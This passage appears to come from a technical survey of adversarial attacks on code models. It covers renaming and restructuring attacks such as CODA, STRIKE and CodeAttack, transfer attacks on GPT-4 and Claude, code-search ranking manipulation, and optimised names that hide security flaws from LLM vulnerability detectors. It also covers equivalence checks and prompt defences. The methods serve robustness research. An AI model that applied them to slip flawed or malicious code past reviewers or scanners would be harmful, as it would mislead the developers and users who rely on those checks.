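| Vulnerabilities | 52.29 | 50.51 | 69.18 | 1,080 | 862 | 588 |
| Authorship | 34.98 | 64.70 | 73.39 | 683 | 775 | 1,030 |
| Problems, Java | 50.50 | 74.03 | 75.12 | 959 | 962 | 816 |
| Problems, Python | 58.30 | 56.67 | 77.88 | 514 | 919 | 514 |
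| Problems, C | 53.50 | 59.75 | 72.96 | 525 | 341 | 538 |

RNNS is less clearly ahead in efficiency, using the fewest queries on only eight of the 18 models. Its pool of names is much larger than ALERT's, which probably explains part of its advantage. When the researchers removed the limits on similarity and length, the success rate rose on every model, by 1.7 to 18.4 percentage points.

The search method also affects the results. With the same names, the team tested particle swarm optimisation, which moves a population of candidates towards the best ones found so far. Across three tasks, it needed four to seven times as many queries as RNNS and succeeded less often. On Java problems, it succeeded 47.3% of the time with 5,076 queries. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of the search direction. To do that, the team would have to run RNNS with the seed fixed or chosen at random.

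### Borrowing from programs with another label

CODA, the attack in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, takes its changes from programs that the model assigns to a different class. It finds the class that the model ranks second for the program under attack, samples 256 training programs from that class, and keeps the 64 most similar ones as references, ignoring identifier names when it compares programs.

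CODA then makes the program more like the references without changing its behaviour. If the references contain 30 `while` loops and 10 `for` loops, it rewrites each `for` loop as a `while` loop with probability 0.75. It creates 64 variants and keeps the one closest to the references. Next it replaces the program's names with names from the references, most similar pairs first, and queries the model after each replacement. In one example, CodeBERT recognises a sorting function with 96.52% confidence. CODA turns its `for` loops into `while` loops and renames `a` and `n` to `t` and `len`, which come from a function that checks for palindromes. The model then predicts "palindrome" with 90.88% confidence.

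ITGen takes another approach to saving queries by treating renaming as a Bayesian optimisation problem. Bayesian optimisation is a general method for finding good options when testing many of them is impractical. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses that model to predict each untested option's score and how uncertain that prediction is. It then tests an option whose predicted score is high or very uncertain. Like RNNS, ITGen uses past queries to choose the next names, and every program it tests contains real names.

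### Language models that rewrite blocks of code

STRIKE, the attack in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (September 2026), uses a large language model to propose structural changes. A parser divides the program into blocks, and the language model suggests ten rewrites of a block at a time. The first pass adds a few lines that do nothing, the second replaces control structures with equivalent ones, and the third reorders independent statements. STRIKE discards rewrites that don't parse, keeps the five most similar to the original block, and searches for the combination that most harms the code model under attack.

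If the attack still hasn't succeeded, STRIKE renames identifiers. It collects names from the 32 least similar programs in a sample of 256, whereas CODA uses the most similar ones. For each identifier, it keeps the 30 names closest to the original and searches them greedily. It accepts the best name even if it makes the attack slightly worse, and stops after two such steps in a row.

Renaming tools are designed to preserve a program's behaviour, but a language model can change it by mistake when rewriting code. STRIKE therefore needs separate checks that the behaviour is unchanged before it can count a success.

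The table gives average success rates in percent on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5. Some cells are empty because CODA needs class labels and the released code for ITGen and BeamAttack doesn't cover every task.

| Task | STRIKE | CODA | ITGen | BeamAttack | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 35.50 | 24.55 | 20.65 | 14.16 | 17.85 |
| Vulnerability detection | 98.54 | 93.32 | – | – | 63.10 |
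| Summarisation | 73.51 | – | – | 37.26 | 48.44 |

The paper reports an average of 61.10 for ALERT on vulnerability detection, but its results for the three models average 63.10. BeamAttack does worse than ALERT on both tasks they share, whereas Du and colleagues found that it did better, so the ranking of these attacks evidently depends on the set-up.

The clone-detection results are the most informative because the models' accuracy before the attack was over 96%. On vulnerability detection, a yes-or-no task where guessing would be right about half the time, it was only about 64%, so many of the model's correct answers may have been close calls that almost any change would reverse. ALERT likewise succeeded on 53.62% of programs against Yang and colleagues' CodeBERT detector, which was 63.76% accurate, but on only 4.23% in Du and colleagues' test, where the detector was 98.70% accurate. The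 two tests used different programs and languages, so accuracy may not be the only cause of the difference.

There is also some doubt about which programs STRIKE attacked. The paper identifies the vulnerability data as Juliet, a suite of C test cases. But the number of programs and CodeBERT's accuracy exactly match those that Yang and colleagues report for functions from two open-source projects, FFmpeg and QEMU.

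For summarisation, an attack succeeds if the new summary's overlap score with the human-written one falls to zero. The models' scores averaged only about 19 to 20 out of 100 before the attack, which means many summaries already had little overlap.

The three main target models are small and old. The paper also reports a 99.96% success rate on vulnerability detection against the newer Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, but that model's accuracy was only about 62%.

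STRIKE adds structural rewrites but still relies mostly on renaming. Its success rate on CodeBERT averaged 76.95% over the three tasks. It fell to 63.04% without the structural rewrites and to 28.89% without renaming.

### Query costs and the missing gradient

On CodeBERT, STRIKE needed about 906 queries per program for clone detection, 1,505 for vulnerability detection and 155 for summarisation, plus around four or five requests to the language model. DAMP, which uses the gradient, tests at most six renamed programs on code2vec. The difference matters most when the model runs on someone else's server, because the operator can limit queries or notice an unusual number of them.

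Without a gradient, the attacker also tests only a small part of the vocabulary. DAMP uses the gradient to score every name at once, while ALERT tries about 30 names per variable and RNNS up to 360, so their success depends on a good name being among those candidates.

Well-chosen candidates can make up for much of the lack of gradients. The CODA paper compares its attack with CARROT, which uses gradients to guide renaming and the insertion of dead code. Averaged over five tasks on CodeBERT, CODA succeeded on 73.04% of programs and CARROT on 42.94%, and CODA ran the model about 66% less often. Gradients weren't the only difference between the attacks, since CODA also had access to labelled training programs and could change loops. Wang and colleagues' code-search attack better isolates the effect of gradients, and it kept about four fifths of its effect without them.

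The lack of gradients may hinder targeted attacks more than untargeted ones. RNNS made a model attribute a program to a chosen one of 66 authors only 6.4% of the time. With so many classes, the target's probability may stay close to zero whichever variable name the attacker tries, giving the search little guidance. Quiring and colleagues achieved much higher targeted success rates without gradients, but they used a wider range of transformations and, in the stronger version of their attack, samples of the target's code.

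Most of these searches also need the model's probabilities. If a classifier returns only a label, MHM can't compute its acceptance ratio, and ALERT and RNNS can't measure which of two unsuccessful names came closer to changing the label. CODA would be less affected because it uses the probabilities only to find the model's second most probable label. It then orders its changes by similarity and checks only whether the label has changed.

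## Testing whether attacked programs are equivalent and natural

An attack's success rate normally counts changed answers, whether or not the altered program still does the same job. Yang and colleagues, for instance, define it as the share of correctly classified programs for which the model's answer changes after the attack. If an attack accidentally makes a safe function faulty and a detector then reports a fault, the detector is right, but the attack still counts as a success under this definition.

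Even a few invalid candidates can distort the result, because the search keeps whichever programs change the model's answer. Suppose an attack tests 10,000 candidates, and 2% are invalid because they behave differently from the original program. If the model's answer changes on half of these 200 programs and on 1% of the 9,800 valid ones, the search keeps 100 invalid programs and 98 valid ones, so about half of the apparent successes are invalid.

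*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (2021) corrects for altered programs that don't compile by multiplying the relative drop in the model's score by the share that do. This assumes that valid and invalid programs lower the score equally. If half the programs compile and lower the score by 10%, while the other half don't compile and lower it by 50%, the average drop is 30% and the corrected figure is 15%, which is still higher than the 10% drop from the programs that compile.

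### What each test can detect

No algorithm can decide equivalence for all programs, so researchers combine partial tests.

| Test | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The text follows the grammar | Undeclared names, wrong types, changed behaviour |
| Compiling | Names and types are also in order | Changed behaviour |
| Running tests | The results match on the chosen inputs | Differences on other inputs |
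| Checking data dependencies | Visible links between statements are intact | Changed operators, hidden links |
| Similarity score | The texts or their vectors are close | Small edits with large effects |
| Human rating | The change looks acceptable to a reader | Errors the reader overlooks |

Similarity scores can rank programs in the wrong order. The method `max` from the earlier sections has 29 tokens and returns the larger of two integers. The table compares three altered versions, all of which compile.

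| Change | Tokens unchanged | `max(2, 5)` | `max(5, 2)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename `best` to `smallest` throughout | 25 of 29 | 5 | 5 |
| Replace `>` with `!=` | 28 of 29 | 5 | 2 |
| Replace `>` with `<` | 28 of 29 | 2 | 2 |

The only equivalent version is the least similar to the original. The version with `<` differs from the original by one comparison operator but is wrong on both inputs. It would pass a dependency check because each statement still reads and writes the same variables.

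Dependency checks are more useful when an attack moves or splits statements. *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* lists as equivalent the rewriting of an `if` and `else` as two separate `if` statements. This is safe only if the first branch leaves the second condition alone:

```java
if (x > 0) x = -1; else x = 1;

if (x > 0) x = -1;
if (x <= 0) x = 1;
```

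If `x` starts at 5, it ends at −1 in the first version. In the second, the first line sets `x` to −1, which makes the next condition true, so `x` ends at 1. A dependency check can detect that the first branch writes a variable the second condition reads, but it could miss a dependency that isn't visible in the text. For example, the statements `a = next();` and `b = next();` share no variable, but if `next` reads from a file, swapping them also swaps the values assigned to `a` and `b`.

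### CodeAttack's looser rules

Most attacks in this field are at least meant to preserve a program's behaviour. *CodeAttack* (Jha and Reddy, 2023) instead assesses the changed code mainly by its similarity to the original, and it may replace keywords, identifiers, literals and operators.

CodeAttack hides each token in turn to find those that most affect the model's output. CodeBERT then proposes 50 substitutes for each of these. A substitute must belong to the same class as the original token, so a keyword can only replace a keyword and an identifier can only replace an identifier, but it may add or drop one operator or bracket, like a typing error. The attack can change up to 40% of the tokens, and the cosine similarity between the old and new code must be at least 0.5. It can rename one occurrence of a variable without renaming the others. In `max`, it could change `return best;` to `return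 a;`, which would make the method always return its first argument.

The table gives the results for CodeBERT, with output scores out of 100. The translation task is from C# to Java, the repair task uses Java and the summarisation task uses PHP. An attack succeeds if the output score falls by a set amount.

| Task | Score before | Score after | Success (%) | Tokens changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
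| Translation | 71.16 | 54.14 | 97.70 | 1.68 | 26 |
| Repair | 61.33 | 52.02 | 99.39 | 1.64 | 26 |
| Summarisation | 19.76 | 10.88 | 88.32 | 2.57 | 204 |

These attacks need far fewer queries than most of the renaming searches, but many of the resulting programs are broken. Three annotators checked a sample by hand and found correct syntax in 70% of the C# programs, 60% of the Java programs and 76.19% of the Python programs. The share that would compile can be no higher. Annotators also rated the altered code's consistency with the original at an average of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1.

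Jha and Reddy defend this choice by distinguishing two channels in code. Compilers use the formal channel, which has to be exact, while people rely on the natural channel of names and comments and can read past a typing error. The models under attack treat code much like ordinary text and don't compile it first, so Jha and Reddy test how small changes to the text affect them. They concede that a model could avoid these attacks by compiling or running the code before processing it.

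The defence works best for summarisation. A missing bracket doesn't change what a function is for, so a good summary should stay the same. The defence is much weaker for translation. In one example, CodeAttack changes the parameter type `byte` to `bytes`, which is not a built-in C# type. The altered method scores 91.69 for similarity to the original, and the translation score falls by 20.04 points. A faithful Java translation would keep the unknown type and score lower for it, because the reference is still a translation of the original program. In repair, the attack can add a second bug, and the model has to fix both to match the reference.

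CodeAttack shows that code models are sensitive to small textual errors. Its success rates aren't comparable with those of attacks that preserve the program's behaviour. Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue for this stricter standard. They replace the requirement that changes to images be too small for a person to see with a requirement that changes to code leave its behaviour the same.

### The evidence for STRIKE

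*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* reports three kinds of evidence on whether STRIKE's changes, some of which a language model writes, are valid. The first is a set of static checks, which inspect the code without running it:

- Inserted code must leave the original statements alone. It can't assign to existing variables, call functions or jump elsewhere.
- A rewritten loop or conditional must keep its conditions, body, side effects and updates.
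- Reordered code must contain the same statements, in the same order wherever one visibly depends on another.
- A new name must replace the old one throughout its scope without clashing with another name.

The table gives the outcomes in percent. "Unverified" means that the check was inconclusive. STRIKE counts an attack as successful only if it passes every applicable check.

| Change | Passed | Failed | Unverified |
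|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting dead code | 98.72 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Replacing control structures | 92.64 | 1.83 | 5.53 |
| Reordering statements | 97.91 | 0.96 | 1.13 |
| Renaming identifiers | 99.58 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The second kind of evidence comes from running programs in the Juliet test suite. The researchers put each altered function back into its full source file, compiled it and ran it with the same inputs as the original. A flawed program had to produce the same category of failure as before, and a safe one had to finish normally with the same output. They excluded cases that didn't compile or gave no reliable result. The success rates below, in percent, cover only the remaining programs. A confirmed success also requires unchanged behaviour in this test.

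| Model | Programs tested | Behaviour unchanged | Success | Confirmed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 88.29 | 98.61 | 98.82 | 97.57 |
| CodeGPT | 88.16 | 98.78 | 98.71 | 97.62 |
| CodeT5 | 87.80 | 98.39 | 97.83 | 96.35 |

Invalid programs raised the success rate by only 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points here. Invalid programs could be more common among the 12% without a result, since this group includes any program that no longer compiles after a change. The result also depends on the programs coming from Juliet, which is in doubt for the reasons given in the preceding section.

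For the third kind of evidence, 12 people with at least a master's degree in computer science each rated 330 pairs of original and altered programs. They scored how natural the change looked and how similar the programs were, from 1 to 5. The study didn't ask them to judge whether the two programs behaved the same. STRIKE scored highly on naturalness and about as well as the renaming attacks on similarity, while CODA scored lower on both. Agreement between the raters was 0.679 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

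The paper also measures similarity with CodeBERT's vectors. For clone detection, the averages for five attacks range only from 94.05% to 98.36%, so the measure barely separates them. Using it to check whether a program's meaning has changed also means relying on the kind of model that the attacks fool.

### Isolated functions and whole projects

STRIKE has no execution results for clone detection or summarisation because the datasets consist mostly of single functions taken from their projects. A function containing `return cart.total(rates);` can't compile without the class that defines `cart`, so a compilation failure isn't evidence that the attack broke the code. A researcher could write a substitute class, but would also have to invent its behaviour and suitable inputs, and a test might then exercise little of the original code.

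Whole projects allow much stronger tests. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) describes 14 transformations for Python and applies each one separately, wherever possible, in three open-source projects. All of the projects' tests, about 43,000 in total, gave the same outcomes as before. The paper notes that this doesn't prove equivalence, because the tests don't cover all of the code.

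Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, checked equivalence more thoroughly in C and C++ projects. They rebuilt each altered project and ran its own tests. They then fuzzed the original program for 48 hours, automatically generating large numbers of inputs, replayed the collected inputs on the altered version and rejected it if any output differed. They also replayed an input known to trigger the original vulnerability.

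Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that even this can't guarantee equivalence. One gap is that the inputs come from fuzzing the original program. If the rewrite introduces an error that appears only when a length is exactly 4,096, fuzzing the original may not have tested that length.

When no suitable tests exist, researchers can check the rewriting rules instead of each program. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes a tool with 111 fixed rules, which its developers inspected by hand. A language model chooses where to apply a rule and fills in a few permitted values, but it can't write other code. The tool then checks the program's syntax and external interface. This removes one source of error in attacks like STRIKE, as long as the rules are correct.

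### Published rules that change behaviour

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found that many published transformations do not always preserve semantics when other researchers reuse them. They took 39 transformations from the released code of four earlier papers, including Quiring and colleagues' attack on authorship models, and applied them to C functions from a vulnerability dataset. They read up to 20 altered functions for each transformation. For 23 of the 39, the semantics of at least one function had changed.

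One faulty transformation moves a variable's declaration into a loop. It would break code like this:

```c
int i;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) sum += a[i];
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) a[i] = 0;
```

When two loops share a variable `i` declared before them, moving the declaration into the first loop, as in `for (int i = 0; ...)`, leaves the second loop using an undeclared variable. One tool renamed variables without accounting for assembly code inside a C function.

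A single bad function was enough to reject a transformation, so the result doesn't mean that 59% of altered programs in the literature are invalid. Some rules may also have worked on the programs they were designed for, which in Quiring and colleagues' case were complete contest programs. The 16 transformations that passed may still contain errors, since one that breaks 5% of functions has a 36% chance of passing 20 random checks.

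Invalid programs probably don't explain every successful attack, because the 16 transformations that passed the audit still changed the answers of two vulnerability detectors 49% of the time. Both detectors were only 62% to 65% accurate before the transformations, so many of the answers that changed may already have been close to the decision threshold.

### Whether the changes look natural

An equivalent program can still look odd. Yang and colleagues showed four people with at least four years of programming experience new variable names in 100 short C functions. The participants rated their agreement with the statement "The new variable name looks natural and preserves the original meaning" from 1 to 5. ALERT's names averaged close to 4, while MHM's random names averaged 1.86. MHM scored only slightly below ALERT when it used ALERT's candidate names, so the choice of candidates explains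 most of the difference.

The statement combines two questions. ALERT's replacement of `buffer` with `queue` may look natural, but a queue is a particular kind of buffer. A rater who noticed this would have to decide which half of the statement to score. The study also compares names only on functions where all the attacks succeeded.

Developers don't necessarily agree on what "natural" means. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) interviewed four senior developers, three of whom were unsure about the concept. They used the interviews to define a change as unnatural if it makes the code less readable or breaks its conventions. Ten developers then applied this definition to 1,098 altered Java programs, with five judging each one. They found 58.8% natural and 19.3% unnatural, and the remaining 21.9% fell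 into neither group.

Whether the changes are natural affects measured robustness. Natural changes accounted for only 52.4% of the inputs on which program-repair models proved unreliable. But when Le-Cong and colleagues used natural changes alone, the models' predictions still changed for 8.8% to 29.4% of the bugs, depending on the model. Du and colleagues found that attacks with higher success rates tended to produce less natural code. They suggest that odd names work partly because they fall outside the range of the model's training data.

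Human ratings are also expensive. Assessing the 1,098 altered programs took about 60 working hours and cost around $800. Le-Cong and colleagues tried to automate the ratings by measuring how much less predictable the altered code is to a language model. The best version of this measure ranks a natural change above an unnatural one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A favourable rating may also result from asking an easy question. In the user study for *NatGVD* (2025), an attack on vulnerability detectors that restructures code, all ten participants accepted the changes as natural, but four said they wouldn't themselves split conditions or convert `while` loops to `for` loops in that way. Naturalness helps an attacker if a colleague will review the code, but not if only an automatic scanner will check it.

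### Whether a misleading name changes the right answer

Renaming a variable can't remove a security flaw or change what a function returns. It's less clear that the right answer stays the same when the task is to name a method or summarise it. Consider this method:

```java
double f(double price, double tax) { return price * (1 + tax); }
```

A good summary of a function might be "adds tax to a price". If an attacker renames the parameters to `balance` and `interest`, a person who sees only the new version would probably write "adds interest to a balance". The arithmetic is the same, but only the names showed its purpose. A model that gives the second summary has arguably read the code correctly, yet it would be marked wrong when compared with the original summary.

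Yefet and colleagues take the opposite view, that a method's correct name stays the same after any change that preserves its behaviour. Their sorting example supports this view. After the attacker renames `array` to `ttypes`, the method still compares and swaps neighbouring elements, so the prediction "contains" is wrong whatever the variable is called. The two views conflict only where the code's behaviour fits both answers.

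A model attacked in this way probably often predicts a different name that still fits the method, because one method body can suit several names. *Deep Learning-Based Identification of Inconsistent Method Names* (2025) describes a search of project histories for names that didn't fit the code, using methods that programmers had renamed without changing the body. Manual inspection showed that programmers had made some of these changes for other reasons. Counting every departure from the original name as a successful attack will therefore overstate the model's errors. It would be fairer to ask people who haven't seen the original whether the model's answer fits the altered method.

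A drop in performance when names are changed or removed could mean either that the model relied too much on names or that the attacker removed information the task required. According to *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), earlier work found that misleading names harm code models more than random ones, and that removing meaningful names severely harms tasks that depend on a program's intent.

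Asking for a program's output avoids the problem, because running the program gives the right answer. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) used this task to compare small language models with 50 computer science students. They ran every altered program to confirm that it still worked like the original. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two most accurate models and for the students, grouped by experience.

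| Group | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |
| All students | 40.46 | 38.68 | 38.02 |
| Beginners | 34.21 | 26.67 | 26.32 |
| Intermediate | 45.10 | 43.14 | 37.50 |
| Experts | 40.48 | 44.00 | 55.56 |

Both models did about as well with meaningless names as with the originals, but their accuracy fell by 11 to 12 percentage points with misleading ones. The new names didn't change the right answers, so these were real errors. The students' overall accuracy fell by only about two points. The most experienced of the 50 students were probably a small group, so their improvement may be due to chance. The models date from 2025 and are tiny by current standards, so the size of the drop may differ in newer models.

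## Renaming attacks on large language models

Companies that host large language models usually keep the weights secret, so an attacker can't compute the gradients that DAMP and similar attacks need. The attacker can instead run the attack on a small open model, called the surrogate, and submit the resulting program to the large model. If the program misleads the large model too, the attack has transferred.

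A perturbed vector can't transfer between models in this way, because its numbers have meaning only in the embedding space of the original model. In the toy vocabulary, (−0.1, 0.7) lies halfway between `array` and `ttypes`, but another model might have a different name at that point or use embeddings of a different length. Hosted models also normally accept only text. A renamed program avoids these problems because each model splits it into its own tokens and looks them up in its own table.

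The new name still has to affect both models similarly. Programmers use a word like `sort` in similar code, so different models probably learn similar things about it. A string like `scsqbhj` is more likely to exploit a peculiarity of one network. This may partly explain why Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence that DAMP's attacks transferred between their two graph networks, which process names letter by letter.

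DAMP did transfer when Wang and colleagues adapted it to code search. The functions it altered to fool OASIS also scored 0.11 to 0.16 higher in similarity to the query on three other models. But this is an easier test, because any rise in similarity counts as success, whereas Yefet and colleagues' original attack had to change the model's answer.

### From a small model to GPT-4 and Claude 2

In *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether attacks on a seq2seq model with 48 million parameters also misled the large models of the time. They used Srikant and colleagues' attack, which could change five sites in each program. The attack renames variables but also inserts print statements and dead code, so the results don't measure renaming alone.

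Each large model had to name 1,000 Python functions that the small model had named correctly. For each function, it chose from a list of 500 names, which contained the right one and 499 random ones. The table gives the results in percent. The last three columns cover only the functions that each model named correctly before the attack.

| Model | Correct before attack | Wrong after attack | Wrong with examples in prompt | Wrong with instruction in prompt |
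|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq | 100 | 44.76 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.7 | 29.49 | 30.15 | 24.71 |
| GPT-4 | 67.0 | 21.04 | 14.63 | 16.57 |
| Claude-Instant-1 | 47.4 | 25.11 | 9.70 | 19.20 |
| Claude-2 | 59.6 | 22.99 | 10.91 | 20.97 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 9.0 | 53.33 | 66.67 | 74.44 |

The attack was about half as effective on GPT-4 as on the model it was computed for. CodeLlama's figures are not very informative, because it named only 90 functions correctly before the attack and tended to write long explanations instead of a single word.

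The last two columns show two defences that change only the prompt. One adds examples of attacked programs with their correct names. The other tells the model, before it names the function, to remove the print statements and the branches that never run. Both helped GPT-4 and the Claude models, but the examples did not help GPT-3.5.

Zhang and colleagues then showed GPT-4 an attacked program and a list of the changes an attacker could make, and had it write the instruction. With this instruction, the attack's success rate fell to 6.07% on GPT-3.5 and 3.86% on GPT-4. The instruction also made the two models misname 5.7% and 5.04% of the unaltered functions they had previously got right. Since these error rates are similar to those under attack, the attack had almost no remaining effect.

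These figures also suggest that some of the original 21% came from unstable answers, because adding the examples to the prompt made GPT-4 misname about 8% of unaltered functions. The study didn't test random changes to the programs, so it can't show how much of the effect came from optimising the changes on the small model.

The defence also depends on knowing the attack. A model can delete dead code, but after a renaming it can only guess the original names. A handwritten instruction that also told the models to rename variables was less effective than the one in the table.

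### Misleading a code search engine

Code search engines are an attractive target because most of them compute a vector for each function in advance, separately from the query, then rank the functions by how similar their vectors are to the query's. An attacker who can publish code may therefore be able to push an irrelevant or malicious function to the top of the results by changing the names in its code.

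Wang and colleagues do this with CodeT5+, a model with 110 million parameters, as the surrogate. For each piece of a name, the attack picks the replacement t′ with the highest value of

G(t′) + 0.1 × max over q of e_q · e_t′

where G(t′) is the gradient score described earlier, e stands for a token's embedding, and q ranges over the tokens of the query. The second term favours words that resemble the query. A style rule requires new names to keep at least as many underscores or capital letters as the old ones.

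In one example, the query is "fastest way to load data" and the attacked function writes a table to a file. The attack renames the function from `write_fits` to `load_fast` and renames its variables, but the function still writes a file. Its similarity to the query rises from 0.26 to 0.68 on CodeT5+, and from 0.02 to 0.47 on Nomic-embed-code, a model about 60 times larger.

The main test used CosQA, a benchmark with 500 queries and 500 Python functions. For each query, the attack altered 50 of the wrong functions. The table shows the percentage of queries for which the right function ranked first, and the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the right function's position, multiplied by 100. If the right function always ranked second, the score would be 50.

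| Search model | First place, before | First place, after | Reciprocal rank, before | Reciprocal rank, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 64.0 | 1.2 | 74.08 | 1.79 |
| OASIS | 71.0 | 2.6 | 80.57 | 5.99 |
| Nomic-embed-code | 73.8 | 3.0 | 83.03 | 5.95 |
| Voyage-code-3 | 79.4 | 4.4 | 87.06 | 9.52 |

Voyage-code-3, a commercial model whose weights are not public, ranked the correct function first 58.8 percentage points less often with only five altered functions per query.

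In practice, an attacker would rarely aim so many functions at one query. Wang and colleagues also tested 20 queries on a shared collection of about 500 functions, with one altered function per query. The reciprocal rank fell from 79.0 to 40.8 on CodeT5+, but only from 78.9 to 67.0 on OASIS and from 81.2 to 66.8 on Nomic-embed-code. The right function almost always stayed in the top five, so a programmer who checked several results would still find it.

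The effect also depends on how well a model separates right functions from wrong ones. On CosQA, OASIS gives right functions an average similarity 0.21 higher than wrong ones, and the attack adds 0.18. On CLARC, a C++ benchmark, the gap is 0.31 and the attack adds 0.13, so the reciprocal rank fell from 86.54 to 65.95, a much smaller drop than on CosQA.

An attacker doesn't need to predict the exact query. When Wang and colleagues reworded the CosQA queries after the attack, the altered functions kept most of their gain in similarity. For OASIS, the average gain fell only from 0.18 to 0.17.

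### The same attack on language models

A language model could in principle notice that a function's name doesn't match what it does. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro on RepoQA, in which a model receives a detailed description and has to pick the matching function from a set. They replaced two wrong functions in each set with versions altered using CodeT5+ and left the right function unchanged. The table gives the accuracy in percent, averaged over five programming languages.

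| Attack | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Full attack | 77.0 | 78.0 |
| Without gradients | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| Without resemblance to the query | 88.4 | 86.6 |
| Without the style rule | 90.4 | 91.4 |

The full attack lowered accuracy by about 17 points on both models, though they still chose correctly more than three quarters of the time. Removing the style rule barely changed the attack's effect on the embedding models but reduced its effect on the language models by more than three quarters. Wang and colleagues attribute this reduction to the strange names the attack produces without the rule, which are less effective at misleading a language model.

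Their results on the embedding models may help explain why the attack transfers. The table shows the average gain in similarity on CosQA for attacks computed on CodeT5+.

| Attack | CodeT5+ | Nomic-embed-code |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Without gradients | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Without resemblance to the query | 0.31 | 0.23 |

On CodeT5+, the two parts of the score, gradients and resemblance to the query, are equally important. On Nomic-embed-code, the attack keeps about 90% of its effect without gradients but only 58% without resemblance to the query. The gradient is specific to one model, whereas any search model has to learn that a function called `load_fast` may be relevant to a query about loading.

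Wang and colleagues conclude that search models depend on matching words more than on what the code does, and that larger models have the same problem. They don't establish why attacks transfer between models. Overlapping training data is one possibility, but few developers publish enough detail to test it. Transfer doesn't require a shared vocabulary, because CodeT5+ has a vocabulary of 32,103 tokens and the other three search models have 151,665.

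### Unoptimised names and remembered answers

Many tests of large language models replace names by a fixed rule, without searching for names that make the model fail. They measure how much a model depends on names, but a drop in accuracy doesn't show that an attacker could choose which wrong answer the model gives.

*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four models predict the output of Python programs, which doesn't depend on names. The table gives their accuracy, in percent, on 96 complex solutions to competitive programming problems.

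| Names | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 80.2 |
| Placeholders such as `var1` | 75.5 | 94.5 | 98.6 | 65.3 |
| Strings of look-alike characters | 68.7 | 88.4 | 91.8 | 56.4 |
| Terms from another field | 72.1 | 89.7 | 98.6 | 63.9 |
| Misleading names | 82.3 | 93.8 | 97.2 | 75.5 |

Misleading names did less harm than look-alike strings on every model, and barely affected GPT-4o. By contrast, the small models that Le, Nguyen and Nguyen compared with students handled meaningless names well but not misleading ones. Part of the harm from look-alike strings may arise because the variables are hard to tell apart, rather than because their names have lost meaning.

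Le and colleagues suspected that familiar names also help models recall answers from their training data. To test this, they changed the programs' inputs so that the correct outputs changed too, then counted how often a model still gave the old output. GPT-4o gave the old output for 13 of the competitive programming solutions when they kept their original names, 5 when the names were replaced with look-alike strings, and 2 when they were replaced with misleading names. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3.

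So names can act as cues for remembered answers, and renaming may lower a score partly by removing those cues. But recall doesn't explain everything. Look-alike strings lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy by 7.5 points even though it never gave an old output on these programs.

Shen and colleagues come closer to measuring control over the model's answer. They replace a program's names with those from an unrelated program and find that the model's output often moves towards the unrelated program's meaning. The large models in their study were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, all from 2024 or earlier.

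### Hiding security flaws

In vulnerability detection, an attacker wants the model to judge a flawed function harmless. Sun and colleagues used ten flawed C and C++ functions to optimise a single new name on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, then used that name in thousands of others. They also optimised names directly on four of the detectors. The table shows the percentage of detected flaws that each kind of renaming hid.

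| Detector | Name optimised on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Name optimised on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| CodeAstra-7B | 4.72 | 85.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.66 | 43.49 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 1.31 | 16.27 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 26.94 | 92.60 |
| GPT-4o | 31.09 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 10.62 | – |

Access to the weights makes a large difference on some models. Random renaming hid between 7% and 30% of flaws, depending on the model. Of the six transfer results, two fall below this range, two within it and two only slightly above it, so they don't establish that optimising a name on one model makes it more harmful to another model than a random name would be.

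GPT-5-mini was the more resistant of the two hosted models. Even a name optimised on the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B hid only 13.4% of the flaws GPT-5-mini had found. But GPT-5-mini also reported flaws in 54% of harmless functions, so its resistance may partly reflect a tendency to answer "vulnerable".

Other studies agree that renaming affects detection, though not always for the worse. *SoK* (2025) reports that renaming was effective against all six language models it covers, and that a model's accuracy on ordinary code poorly predicted its robustness. In *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025), renaming variables, methods and classes misled only some of the models. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that obfuscating code sometimes improved detection by removing misleading cues. Models with fewer than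 8 billion parameters were the least stable, and increasing size beyond that brought diminishing returns.

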